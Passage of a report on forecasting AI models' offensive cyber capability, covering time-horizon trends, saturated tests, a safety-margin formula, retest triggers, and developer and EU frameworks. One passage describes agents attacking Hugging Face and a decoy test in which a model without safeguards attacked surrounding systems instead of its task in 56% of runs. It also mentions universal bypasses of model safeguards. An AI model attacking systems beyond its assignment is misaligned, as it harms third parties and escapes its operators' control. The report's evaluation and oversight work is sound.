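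A model may also be able to retry. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, always notices when it has failed, and gets one more independent try, its reliability per step becomes 99%. Its chance of completing all 32 steps then rises from 3% to 72%. A new model or scaffold could therefore do far better on a long attack just by being better at noticing mistakes, even if it were no better at each step on the first try.

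Multiplication across steps can't explain jumps of every size. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all of ten attempts at Zero Energy. At 95% confidence, its success rate could have been as high as 26%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs are consistent with a rate as low as 76%. Even with these favourable figures, going from 26% to 76% on an attack with 32 equal and independent steps would require the failure rate per step to fall by a factor of about five, or more than two halvings, between the two models.

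### When a test becomes too easy

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so a better model can't score much higher. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with that limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

If the six tasks are a random sample of tasks of that length, the model's perfect score is consistent with a true success rate on such tasks anywhere from 61% to 100%, at 95% confidence. The model might be just as reliable on tasks that take an expert a week. AISI has no tasks that long, so it can't measure how quickly the model's reliability falls as tasks get longer. This is why its estimates for the two models have such large upper error bars.

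AISI keeps the token limit partly to delay saturation. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. The limit also keeps the results comparable over time.

When a model saturates a benchmark by getting the maximum score, forecasters can't tell how far its ability exceeds what the test can measure, so they can't tell how large the last improvement was. Later models then get the same score, which makes progress seem to have stopped. For example, Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic used, in all ten attempts at each, so a successor with twice the ability would get the same 100% score.

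When success rates no longer distinguish models, evaluators can still compare them for a while by measuring time and cost. On Zero Energy, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. But Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. This drop of about 60% in cost matters to anyone whose security depends on the attack being too expensive.

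Graded tests also remain useful for longer, provided the top grade is hard to reach. In September 2026 Anthropic was still using the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz tests, and Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on them than Claude Opus 5. A harder pass-or-fail test solves the problem only if some models score between no successes and complete success. Results on Zero Energy went from one to the other with nothing in between, so they show that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol but not by how much.

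### A break in the trend, or coarse tests?

Progress may have sped up in 2026, or it may have continued at roughly its earlier rate and only looked like a series of jumps because the tests had few long tasks and pass-or-fail results.

The first evidence for a break is that two models from different developers exceeded both of AISI's time-horizon trends within weeks of each other. The results at the end of the year also support it. No publicly released model had completed "The Last Ones" before April, but GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, could complete a much harder range every time. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level below its highest level of cyber risk, but couldn't rule out the highest level for Astra. Peter Haigh interprets the change the same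 way in the title of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The best evidence against a break in the trend comes from software tasks. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4.0. Anthropic believes Mythos Preview's gains in hacking came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, a sharp break in hacking ability should probably have come with a larger change in the doubling time for software tasks. But METR's longest tasks may have been too easy to show such a change.

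XBOW's results also suggest that Mythos Preview was ahead of other models, but not by a wide margin. The Decoder reports that XBOW often got equal or better results for less money by giving more time to an agent based on GPT-5.5. AISI's surprise at Zero Energy shows that its forecast was wrong, but its experts could have misjudged how hard the range was without any change in the rate of progress.

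The evidence doesn't settle the question, and both readings could be partly right. Progress had already accelerated before Mythos Preview, according to AISI's revision of its estimate from 8 months to 4.7 months, and coarse tests could have exaggerated a further acceleration.

The two readings have different implications for older negative findings. If there was a break, the findings from early 2026 may have been sound when evaluators made them and then gone out of date faster than anyone expected. If the tests were coarse, some of those findings were weak from the start, because a model that completed no attacks may have been only a small improvement away from completing one. Records of partial progress would help to distinguish the two readings. If the tests were coarse, the number of steps completed, or of attempts that gained partial control, should rise fairly evenly from model to model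 even when full successes jump.

The readings also lead to different forecasts. Suppose the newest model's horizon appears to be twice as long as a 4.7-month doubling time predicted. If the excess is an artefact of the test, the horizon a year from now will be 5.9 times the trend's value for today. If the excess is real but was a one-off jump, the horizon will be 11.7 times that value, and models will reach each later level 4.7 months earlier than predicted. If the jump began a new trend with a doubling time of three months, the horizon will be 32 times that value. A forecaster who fits one curve through all the data will get a figure in between, and will probably underestimate the pace if a faster trend has begun.

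With only two or three models after the possible break, nobody can estimate the new rate with much confidence. Using only those models would give too much weight to whichever one happened to do unusually well, while including the earlier models assumes that the rate hasn't changed. It is safer to calculate all three forecasts and check whether the decision depends on which is right. If the newest models have saturated the test, all three forecasts should start from a lower bound on those models' ability, not a best estimate.

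AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular level of capability. Engadget reports that in December 2026, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. The newest analysis covered by this advice was then about 11 months old. In that time, the horizon would have grown 2.6-fold with a doubling time of eight months, or fivefold with one of 4.7 months.

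## Calculating a safety margin

The best models' time horizons double every few months, so anyone who relies on a finding that AI cannot yet hack has to allow for growth between the test and the day protection is ready. "Safety margin" can mean this allowance, but people also use the term for two other things.

### Three kinds of margin

A developer can build in a safety margin by setting the threshold for action below the level at which serious harm begins. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, recommends this to developers and governments. It advises developers to act when a model adds "substantial" risk, before the risk becomes "severe". If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, it suggests a threshold as low as halfway to the level of a human expert.

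An error allowance covers the possibility that the model can already do more than the test showed. Evaluators can compare the danger threshold with the upper end of their confidence interval instead of their best estimate. If the interval includes the threshold, Raman and colleagues advise running a larger test. A larger sample reduces only chance error, so the user also needs an elicitation factor to account for what the model could do with tools that nobody tried.

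A time margin covers what happens after the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new capabilities reaching users with the time people need to assess each one and respond. If the interval is shorter, the response may come too late. The paper adds that a shorter interval doesn't prove anyone is in danger, because existing safeguards may already cover the new capability.

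These margins aren't interchangeable. "Halfway to expert level" is a smaller margin than it sounds if the scale is time horizon, because halving the threshold gains only one doubling. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, an organisation that needs six months to replace its equipment would still be too late.

Developers don't always make clear which margin they mean. Google DeepMind says in its safety framework that it may test more often, or change the score that triggers an alert, if progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the framework never defines the buffer, and that by the time a developer notices a jump in capability, the jump may be too large for its protective measures. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, is more specific. It has the developer publish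 its best estimate of what a dangerous model would score and a lower score below which it is confident that a model isn't dangerous, so anyone can see how large the margin is.

### Safety factors in engineering

Engineers have long used margins like these. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) gives the example of a bridge designer who looks up the strength of the steel and divides it by a safety factor of 3. The design passes if the load on each beam stays below the reduced figure. The factor allows for variation in the steel and for uncertainty about the bridge's surroundings.

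For an AI model, the danger threshold corresponds to the steel's strength and the time horizon to the load. If the threshold is 40 hours and the measured horizon is 2 hours, the safety factor is 20, which looks far better than the bridge's. If the same model reaches 14 hours with a larger token budget, the factor is 2.9, about the same as the bridge's. But the time horizon, unlike the traffic on a bridge, doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a factor of 2.9 falls to 1 in about seven months.

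Engineers also know far more about what their factor has to cover. They have tested a lot of steel and can estimate how often a beam will be weaker than expected. Nobody has comparable data on the horizon at which AI models start to cause serious damage. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the risks of advanced AI as fat-tailed and sparsely sampled, meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than a bell curve would suggest and there are few observations to estimate them from. It also points out that high-reliability engineering mostly doesn't face an adversary. An attacker, unlike the wind, looks for the weakest point and tries another after the defender strengthens it. So we have no good reason to expect a factor of 3 to be right for AI just because it works for bridges.

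*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that where a wide margin is impractical, engineers can compensate with more frequent inspections. This practice does carry over to AI in the form of more frequent tests, but they don't make it any quicker to replace a hospital's equipment.

### The rule

A negative finding holds until protection is ready if

H × E × 2^((R + L)/D) < H*

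- H is the measured time horizon, in hours.
- E is the elicitation factor, the number by which better use of the same model would multiply H.
- R is the number of months until the next test.
- L is the lead time in months.
- D is the doubling time in months.
- H* is the danger threshold, expressed as a time horizon in hours.

H × E is the horizon of today's best model when somebody uses it well. The rest of the left-hand side projects that figure forward. In the worst case, a dangerous model appears just after today's test. The organisation won't find out until the next test, R months later, and will then need another L months to protect itself, so the rule adds R and L. L should include the time needed to analyse the results and get a budget approved.

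The same rule can be written in months. The time until the best models reach the threshold is

M = D × log₂(H* / (H × E))

and the finding holds if M is greater than R + L. The logarithm counts the doublings that remain, and D converts them into months.

### A worked example from mid-2026

Suppose an assessor in mid-2026 is advising an organisation that needs six months to install protection and plans to review the evidence every three months. The assessor starts with the 2-hour horizon that AISI estimated for the most advanced models at 2.5 million tokens per task, and assumes a danger threshold of 40 hours, about one working week for a skilled attacker.

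Without correcting for elicitation, the horizon has to grow 20-fold to reach the threshold, which takes 4.3 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, the margin is a little over 20 months. The organisation needs nine months, so the finding seems to hold comfortably.

However, the same models reached about 14 hours with 50 million tokens, so E is 7. The horizon then has to grow only 2.9-fold, or 1.5 doublings, which takes about 7 months, so the rule fails. The horizon would be about 53 hours by the time protection was ready.

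With AISI's steeper trend at the larger budget, D falls to 2.9 months (4.7/1.6) and the margin falls to about 4.5 months. The horizon after nine months would then be about 117 hours, almost three times the threshold.

The organisation should therefore start work now rather than wait for another test. If it does and the doubling time is 4.7 months, protection will be ready about a month before the best models reach the threshold. If the doubling time is 2.9 months, protection will still be about six weeks late, so the organisation will also need temporary measures.

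The 2.9-month figure is rough because the calculation combines two periods. AISI fitted the steeper trend only to models from the previous year, while the 4.7-month figure covers the period since late 2024. Both the 14 hours and the 40 hours are also longer than any task in AISI's suite, so the suite can't show directly when a model has crossed the threshold.

An organisation that wants to rely only on the model's lack of ability shouldn't lengthen the margin on the grounds that most attackers can't freely use the best models. Open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in July 2026, and if attackers could use only those, the margin would be longer by the same amount. It would be 11 to 14 months with a 4.7-month doubling time, which would satisfy the rule, and 8.5 to 11.5 months with the faster trend, which may or may not be enough. But this adjustment assumes that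 the safeguards on closed models keep attackers out, and AISI has already found universal ways around the best of those safeguards.

### Which number matters most

The table changes one number at a time from the main case, which has H = 2 hours, E = 7, D = 4.7 months and H* = 40 hours.

| Change | Margin in months, to the nearest half | Covers the 9 months needed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | No |
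| E = 1 (no correction) | 20.5 | Yes |
| E = 3.5 | 12 | Yes |
| E = 17 (AISI's curve extended to 200 million tokens) | 1 | No |
| D = 8 months (AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 12 | Yes |
| D = 2.9 months | 4.5 | No |
| H* = 20 hours | 2.5 | No |
| H* = 80 hours | 12 | Yes |
| H* = 160 hours | 16.5 | Yes |

Doubling E or halving H* always shortens the time to the threshold by one doubling time, which is 4.7 months in the main case. A change in D has a larger effect when the threshold is further away, because D multiplies the number of remaining doublings. If the horizon has to grow more than fourfold, halving D shortens the time more than doubling E does. Here it has to grow only 2.9-fold, so doubling E or halving H* has a larger effect than halving D.

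Leaving out E is the largest avoidable mistake in the example and overstates the margin by about 13 months. The margin changes much less across AISI's estimates of D with one model left out, which range from 4.1 to 5.0 months and give margins of about 6 to 7.5 months. Once the evaluators have measured E, the threshold is the biggest source of uncertainty, because they can't measure it by running the model again. A threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the margin by almost 16 months.

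The assessor can reach a decision without knowing H* precisely. The rule fails if H* is below 53 hours at the slower rate, or below 117 hours (about three weeks of full-time work) at the faster rate. The organisation therefore only has to decide whether a model that can reliably do three weeks of expert work would be dangerous to it. If so, the rule fails at the faster rate.

An assessor can easily count the same gain twice. One way is to apply the factor of 7 to the 14 hours, which already include it. Another is to raise E for future models while using the steeper trend, which already includes newer models' larger gains from extra tokens. Over nine months on that trend, the horizon would grow from 2 hours to 7.5 at 2.5 million tokens and from 14 to 117 at 50 million, so the elicitation factor would rise from 7 to about 15.5 without any adjustment. Also raising E to 15.5 would give 260 hours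 instead of 117. To avoid this, assessors should take the horizon and the doubling time from tests with the same budget and scaffold, and apply an extra factor only for improvements that those tests left out.

### Choosing the danger threshold

The 40 hours in the example did not come from a test. An organisation could hire professionals to break into its own network and record how long they took, but it would still have to decide what success rate it could tolerate from an AI attacker. AISI's horizons are for 80% success, and a model will sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon, as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did on "The Last Ones". If the professionals needed 40 hours and the organisation couldn't accept a 30% chance of a break-in, H* should be well below 40 hours.

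*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a developer or regulator first set the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm, then map the ways an AI system could cause that harm, and finally work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

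Even industries with decades of accident data disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. There is much less data for AI, so they recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but not as the only basis for a decision.

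Most developers have described their cyber thresholds in words. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares these thresholds and finds that many use undefined terms, such as "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's framework, "material uplift" in Amazon's and "meaningful uplift" in Microsoft's. It also criticises developers for treating a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as risky, without giving a probability for either. Raman and Madkour's proposals have some of the same weaknesses. Their cyber threshold is a model with "sufficient expertise and ingenuity" to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, and they define "substantial" only as more than detectable.

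A few developers have used numerical thresholds. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity, but later dropped this, and Jackson and colleagues could find no reason for the change. Meta's framework includes the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. A month is about 160 working hours for one person, and with H* = 160 the rule in the example holds at both growth rates. Evidence that would lead the organisation to act now would therefore not yet worry someone who used Meta's threshold. However, Meta was concerned with undiscovered flaws in popular, well-maintained software, which are much harder to exploit than a published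 flaw in an old machine.

Time horizon is also an imperfect proxy for harm, because how long a task takes an expert may have little to do with the damage it can cause. If an expert needs ten minutes to disable an unpatched hospital machine with a published exploit, H* for that machine is at most ten minutes, and the rule failed long ago. AISI's horizons also don't measure whether a model can stay hidden or how many organisations an attacker could target at once. A model could become much more dangerous in either respect without its horizon changing.

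Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network to bring in such factors. This is a diagram of linked variables, such as the model's skill, the number of attackers and the state of the defences, with a probability for each. New evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. Their worked example is about phishing, and they expect to rely on expert opinion where data is scarce. Choosing H* would still take judgement, but readers could see the judgements behind it and change them.

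### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so Goemans and colleagues say that the safety case for an open model may need to cover risks further into the future.

The rule needs a different form here. A published model doesn't improve when other developers release better ones, so D drops out, but people keep finding better ways to use it. The developer has to ask whether

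H × F < H*

where F is the largest elicitation factor that anyone is likely to achieve while the model is still useful to attackers. Today's E is only a starting point for F. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, makes this argument for inability claims in general. Because later scaffolds might make a released model dangerous, it says, developers must demonstrate a large margin.

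F can grow quickly when prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an attacker can buy ten times as many with the same money. If the horizon kept growing 1.57-fold with each doubling of the budget, as in AISI's tests, ten times the tokens would multiply it by about 4.5, raising a model's horizon from 14 hours to 63. To stay below a 40-hour threshold after that price drop, the model would have to start below 9 hours at today's budget. This calculation leaves out better scaffolds and further training by attackers. The curve might also flatten, which would make the 9-hour limit too strict, but if it doesn't flatten, the developer can't correct the decision.

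Raman and colleagues also advise against counting safeguards towards the margin of an open model, because users can remove them by fine-tuning.

The main counterargument is that a new open model adds little danger if attackers can already download one that is nearly as good. This is sometimes true, and withholding the new model wouldn't take the older one away from anybody. However, Raman and colleagues call this reasoning a slippery slope. If each release only has to be slightly more dangerous than the last, small steps can add up to a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. Comparing each model with what attackers could do without any AI avoids this problem.

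Delay has drawbacks too, but a developer that waits six months can still publish the model afterwards. It can use those months to test larger budgets and better scaffolds, which may show that a smaller margin is enough.

### The case against wide margins

A wide margin makes false alarms more likely. An organisation might replace equipment years before it needs to, or stop taking warnings seriously after several proved false. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists adequate safety margins among the marks of a good framework, but also warns that such measures can cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. Other industries have a similar dispute over the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which companies keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics say the principle is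 vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and holds back innovation.

In cybersecurity, a false alarm can also keep useful tools from defenders. A model that can find software flaws helps people fix them, as when Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox and reported the results to Mozilla. If a wide margin keeps such a model from other defenders, flaws in their software may go unfixed for longer. Raman and colleagues partly agree, noting that software patches are usually cheaper and faster than physical defences against biological or chemical weapons. It may therefore make sense, they suggest, to draw a firm line earlier for those weapons and be more flexible about cyberattacks.

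Wide margins can also make a threshold useless for deciding which models need more protection. Suppose a cautious assessor lowers H* from 40 hours to 20 and doubles E from 7 to 14. The estimated horizon is now 28 hours, so today's models already exceed the threshold and every later one will too. Raman and colleagues warn against setting thresholds so low that any detectable increase in risk counts as intolerable, partly because this would discourage developers from looking for small increases.

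These objections are strongest when crossing a threshold has a single, expensive consequence. Koessler and colleagues describe how several thresholds can trigger different responses. In the example, a horizon of 10 hours might lead the organisation to test more often and get quotes for new equipment, while 20 hours would lead it to place the order. A false alarm at 10 hours would cost very little. Developers can also release a model to only some users. METR's template mentions limiting a model with advanced hacking ability to verified users, which would let some defenders work with it first. This helps a company like Mozilla more than a small business that isn't offered early access.

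The argument about cheap patches applies only to software that somebody still maintains. A hospital with unsupported equipment may have to replace it to defend itself, and the lead time may be years.

Assessors can keep the threshold meaningful by using best estimates for H, E, D and H* and adding the caution once, at the end, where readers can see how large it is. They can also reduce the uncertainty with further testing. For example, if a test at 200 million tokens shows that the curve has flattened, E can stay at 7 and assessors don't need to allow for 17.

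### Weighing the two errors

An organisation can make two mistakes: acting when it could have waited, or waiting when it should have acted. Let p be the probability that models will cross the danger threshold before protection is ready if the organisation waits for the next test. Let A be the cost of acting unnecessarily early, and W the expected loss from waiting too long. Acting now has the lower expected cost if

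p × W > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + W)

To estimate p, the assessor can try a range of values for each uncertain number. For example, E could be 3.5, 7 or 14, H* could be 20, 40 or 80 hours, and D could be 2.9, 4.7 or 8 months. This gives 27 combinations, and with nine months to cover, the rule fails in 17 of them. If all the combinations are equally likely, p is about 63%. They probably aren't, since AISI has already replaced the 8-month estimate of the doubling time. Without the 8-month value, the rule fails in 14 of 18 combinations, or 78%.

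Suppose that protecting the organisation early would waste $200,000 if it proved unnecessary. A serious intrusion would cost $10 million, and being unprotected after models cross the threshold would raise the chance of one by 5 percentage points. The expected loss from waiting too long is $500,000, so the organisation should act if p is above 29%, which it clearly is at 63%.

If being unprotected raised the chance of an intrusion by only half a percentage point, the expected loss would be $50,000, and the organisation should wait unless p was above 80%. A model that can break into a network does no harm there until somebody uses it to do so. Koessler and colleagues say that developers have mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that is. Leaving out the likelihood can make thresholds stricter than they need to be.

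If p is close to the break-even point, the best option may be to pay for a better test. Such a test often costs far less than $200,000 and could show whether E is nearer to 3.5 or 14.

For a decision to publish weights, W includes the harm for as long as people can use the model, while A is only the loss from a delay. The break-even probability is therefore lower, and a small chance of being wrong can justify waiting.

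The two costs often fall on different people. A developer that delays a release loses revenue, but if the release was a mistake, the hospitals that attackers break into pay for most of the damage. A developer that counts only its own losses will choose too small a margin. After seeing the risk estimate, it may also be tempted to decide that the risk is acceptable, so Koessler and colleagues want companies to set their limits in advance and regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set them. They also warn that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone without a stake in the release should therefore check the values of H, E and D, and the developer should record H* and both costs before the test begins.

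## Deciding when to test again and what must trigger it

A safety margin limits how long anyone can rely on a test result. If the best models are ten months from the danger threshold and protection takes six months to install, the next result has to arrive within four months. Evaluators can schedule the next test by date, by growth in the computing power used to train models, or by events such as a new release. Each method has different gaps, so it makes sense to combine them.

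### Testing by date

A fixed date for retesting is easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether it has passed. It also prompts evaluators to look for changes that nobody noticed. But models can improve a lot between two dates. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. An evaluator who tested in August and then every six months would have relied on the 27% score until February. Anthropic's reassuring Firefox result of March 2026 held for about a month.

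The longer the interval, the earlier the alarm has to sound. By the margin rule, with R months between tests, a lead time of L months, a danger threshold H* and a doubling time D, the alarm level can be at most

A = H* / 2^((R + L)/D)

The table uses the earlier example of a 40-hour threshold and six months of lead time.

| Time between tests | Alarm level if D = 4.7 months | Alarm level if D = 2.9 months |
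|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 14.2 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 3 months | 10.6 hours | 4.7 hours |
| 6 months | 6.8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 12 months | 2.8 hours | 0.5 hours |

These alarm levels apply to the time horizon after correction for elicitation, which was about 14 hours for the best models in mid-2026. At the slower growth rate, only the organisation that tested monthly would have had an alarm level above that. Even continuous testing would raise the alarm level only to 16.5 hours, because protections would still take six months to put in place.

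### Testing by training compute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The first version, from 2023, required testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods), and every three months regardless. Anthropic also planned a buffer, with the warning level a sixfold increase in compute below the dangerous level. A model just under the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a 1.5-fold increase below the dangerous level while the evaluators worked. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

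A developer can follow such a schedule during training, months before anyone outside could test the model. But the schedule misses every improvement that needs no new training, such as AISI's sevenfold gain from a larger token budget. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, also notes that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training than before.

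Even when compute tracks ability well, waiting for a fourfold increase in compute before testing again may take too long. If a developer's effective compute grows eightfold a year, it takes eight months to grow fourfold. The best models' time horizon would more than triple in that time if it doubles every 4.7 months. A hospital can't use this schedule, because outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a model.

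*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes a rule requiring a comprehensive assessment after six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic has since moved away from that rule. Under the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which is a matter of judgement. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* reports that version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports every three to six months. Another account, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, adds that Anthropic must publish a discussion of the risks whenever a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report.

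### Testing by event

OpenAI's framework relies mainly on events to trigger testing. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. It also covers major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or publishing the weights.

The table lists events that should reopen a negative finding.

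| Event | Why the finding may no longer hold | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| A new leading model or checkpoint | Evaluators tested a different version | Run a screening test |
| A variant that refuses less | Refusals may have hidden some ability | Repeat the tasks that the old version refused |
| A better scaffold | The same model can do more | Rerun the failed tasks with it |
| A halving of token prices | Attackers can afford twice as many tokens | Raise the test budget to match |
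| An open-weight release | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the model | Fine-tune it and test again |
| A saturated test | Further progress won't show in the scores | Add harder tasks |
| A real incident | It may contradict the finding directly | Compare it with the test record |

A fall in token price is easy to overlook because the model doesn't change. But if the time horizon grows with the token budget as it did in AISI's tests, halving the price has roughly the same effect as three months of progress at a 4.7-month doubling time.

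A new variant of a model can also quickly make a finding out of date. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards on, refused every task in a set that involved exploiting known flaws. GPT-6 Cyber, a variant for security professionals that OpenAI released in November 2026, completed 95% of the tasks. Some of the difference may come from the variant's extra training, so Astra might not have reached 95% without its safeguards.

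OpenAI had to replace a saturated test that summer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen some answers in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

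Incidents can reveal that a needed test doesn't exist. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

A schedule that relies on events to trigger new tests fails when evaluators don't know an event has happened. A developer may have a stronger model in-house, or a criminal group may have built a better scaffold and kept it secret. The schedule can also miss small changes that add up. If each of five updates lengthens the time horizon by 15%, no single update looks important, but together they double it. Evaluators should therefore compare each update with both the version just before it and the last fully tested version.

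### A cheap test that decides when to run the expensive one

Running a full test after every update is impractical. OpenAI instead runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, with preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. If a model reaches such a score, the company can order a "deep dive", which may include expert testing or an outside assessment.

The preset score should be low, because a false alarm leads to one unnecessary full test, while a miss could leave a dangerous model undetected for months. Suppose a dangerous model would solve 20% of tasks of a certain kind, and today's models solve none. A screen of 10 such tasks, with one run at each, would miss the dangerous model 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A screen of 20 would miss it about 1% of the time.

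A screen of 20 tasks with five runs each costs $1,000 at $10 per run. The most demanding test in the earlier table cost $186,000, so running it every month would cost over $2.2 million a year. Running the screen monthly, with two scheduled full tests and two more after false alarms, would cost about $756,000 a year.

Scheduled full tests are still necessary because a monthly screen can miss the same ability every time, for example if its token budget is too small for long attacks. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving the screen a generous budget, recording partial progress and choosing tasks just beyond what the last model could do. A low score on a good screen can help rule out danger, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is dangerous, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges.

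### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the code's rules for the most advanced models. Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

Signatories to the Code must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible changes and errors, such as capability gains after the assessment, tests that didn't draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. It can also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer whose last negative finding held for a month should presumably keep a wider margin than one whose findings have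 held for a year. But the Code sets no minimum margin, so two developers with identical results could choose very different ones.

The signatory must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market. Throughout the model's life, including development, it must also run lighter tests at trigger points that it has described and justified in its safety framework. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the compute available when the model runs, so the Code allows all three kinds of schedule.

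Each signatory reports its assessment to the EU's AI Office and must state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, or something else materially undermines the argument, the signatory must repeat the full assessment and update the report. Possible triggers include further training, new tools, more compute at run time, and evidence that the original tests were poor proxies. A serious incident or near miss also counts, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

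If the developer plans to release a changed model, it must finish the new assessment first. For other triggers it has a "reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define.

A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use haven't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the older model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The older model must have had a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code, which makes it harder for a series of small increases to escape assessment.

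If the older model turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another comparison or carry out the full assessment. If the best models' time horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow 2.4-fold in that period.

The Code also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, so evaluators who start a test on the day the old finding expires will finish about a month late.

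### What companies and state law require

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits (exploits for flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

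Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical cyber level when it can help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm. The framework also sets a lower alert threshold, which is meant to warn the company that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. This threshold serves the same purpose as the alarm level described above.

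Anthropic's 2025 policy treated cyber operations as a capability to investigate and set no formal threshold for them. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a table of capability thresholds in its recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)* lists cyber risks among the threats that Anthropic assesses, but gives a specific threshold only for automated AI research.

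| Company | Early warning for cyber | When it assesses again |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preset scores on automated tests | At each frontier release or major change, with a decision every six months on whether to update its EU report |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | An alert threshold below the critical level | Regularly, and more often if the buffer looks too small |
| Anthropic | A judgement that a model is "significantly more capable" | In Risk Reports every three to six months, with a discussion of risk for such models |

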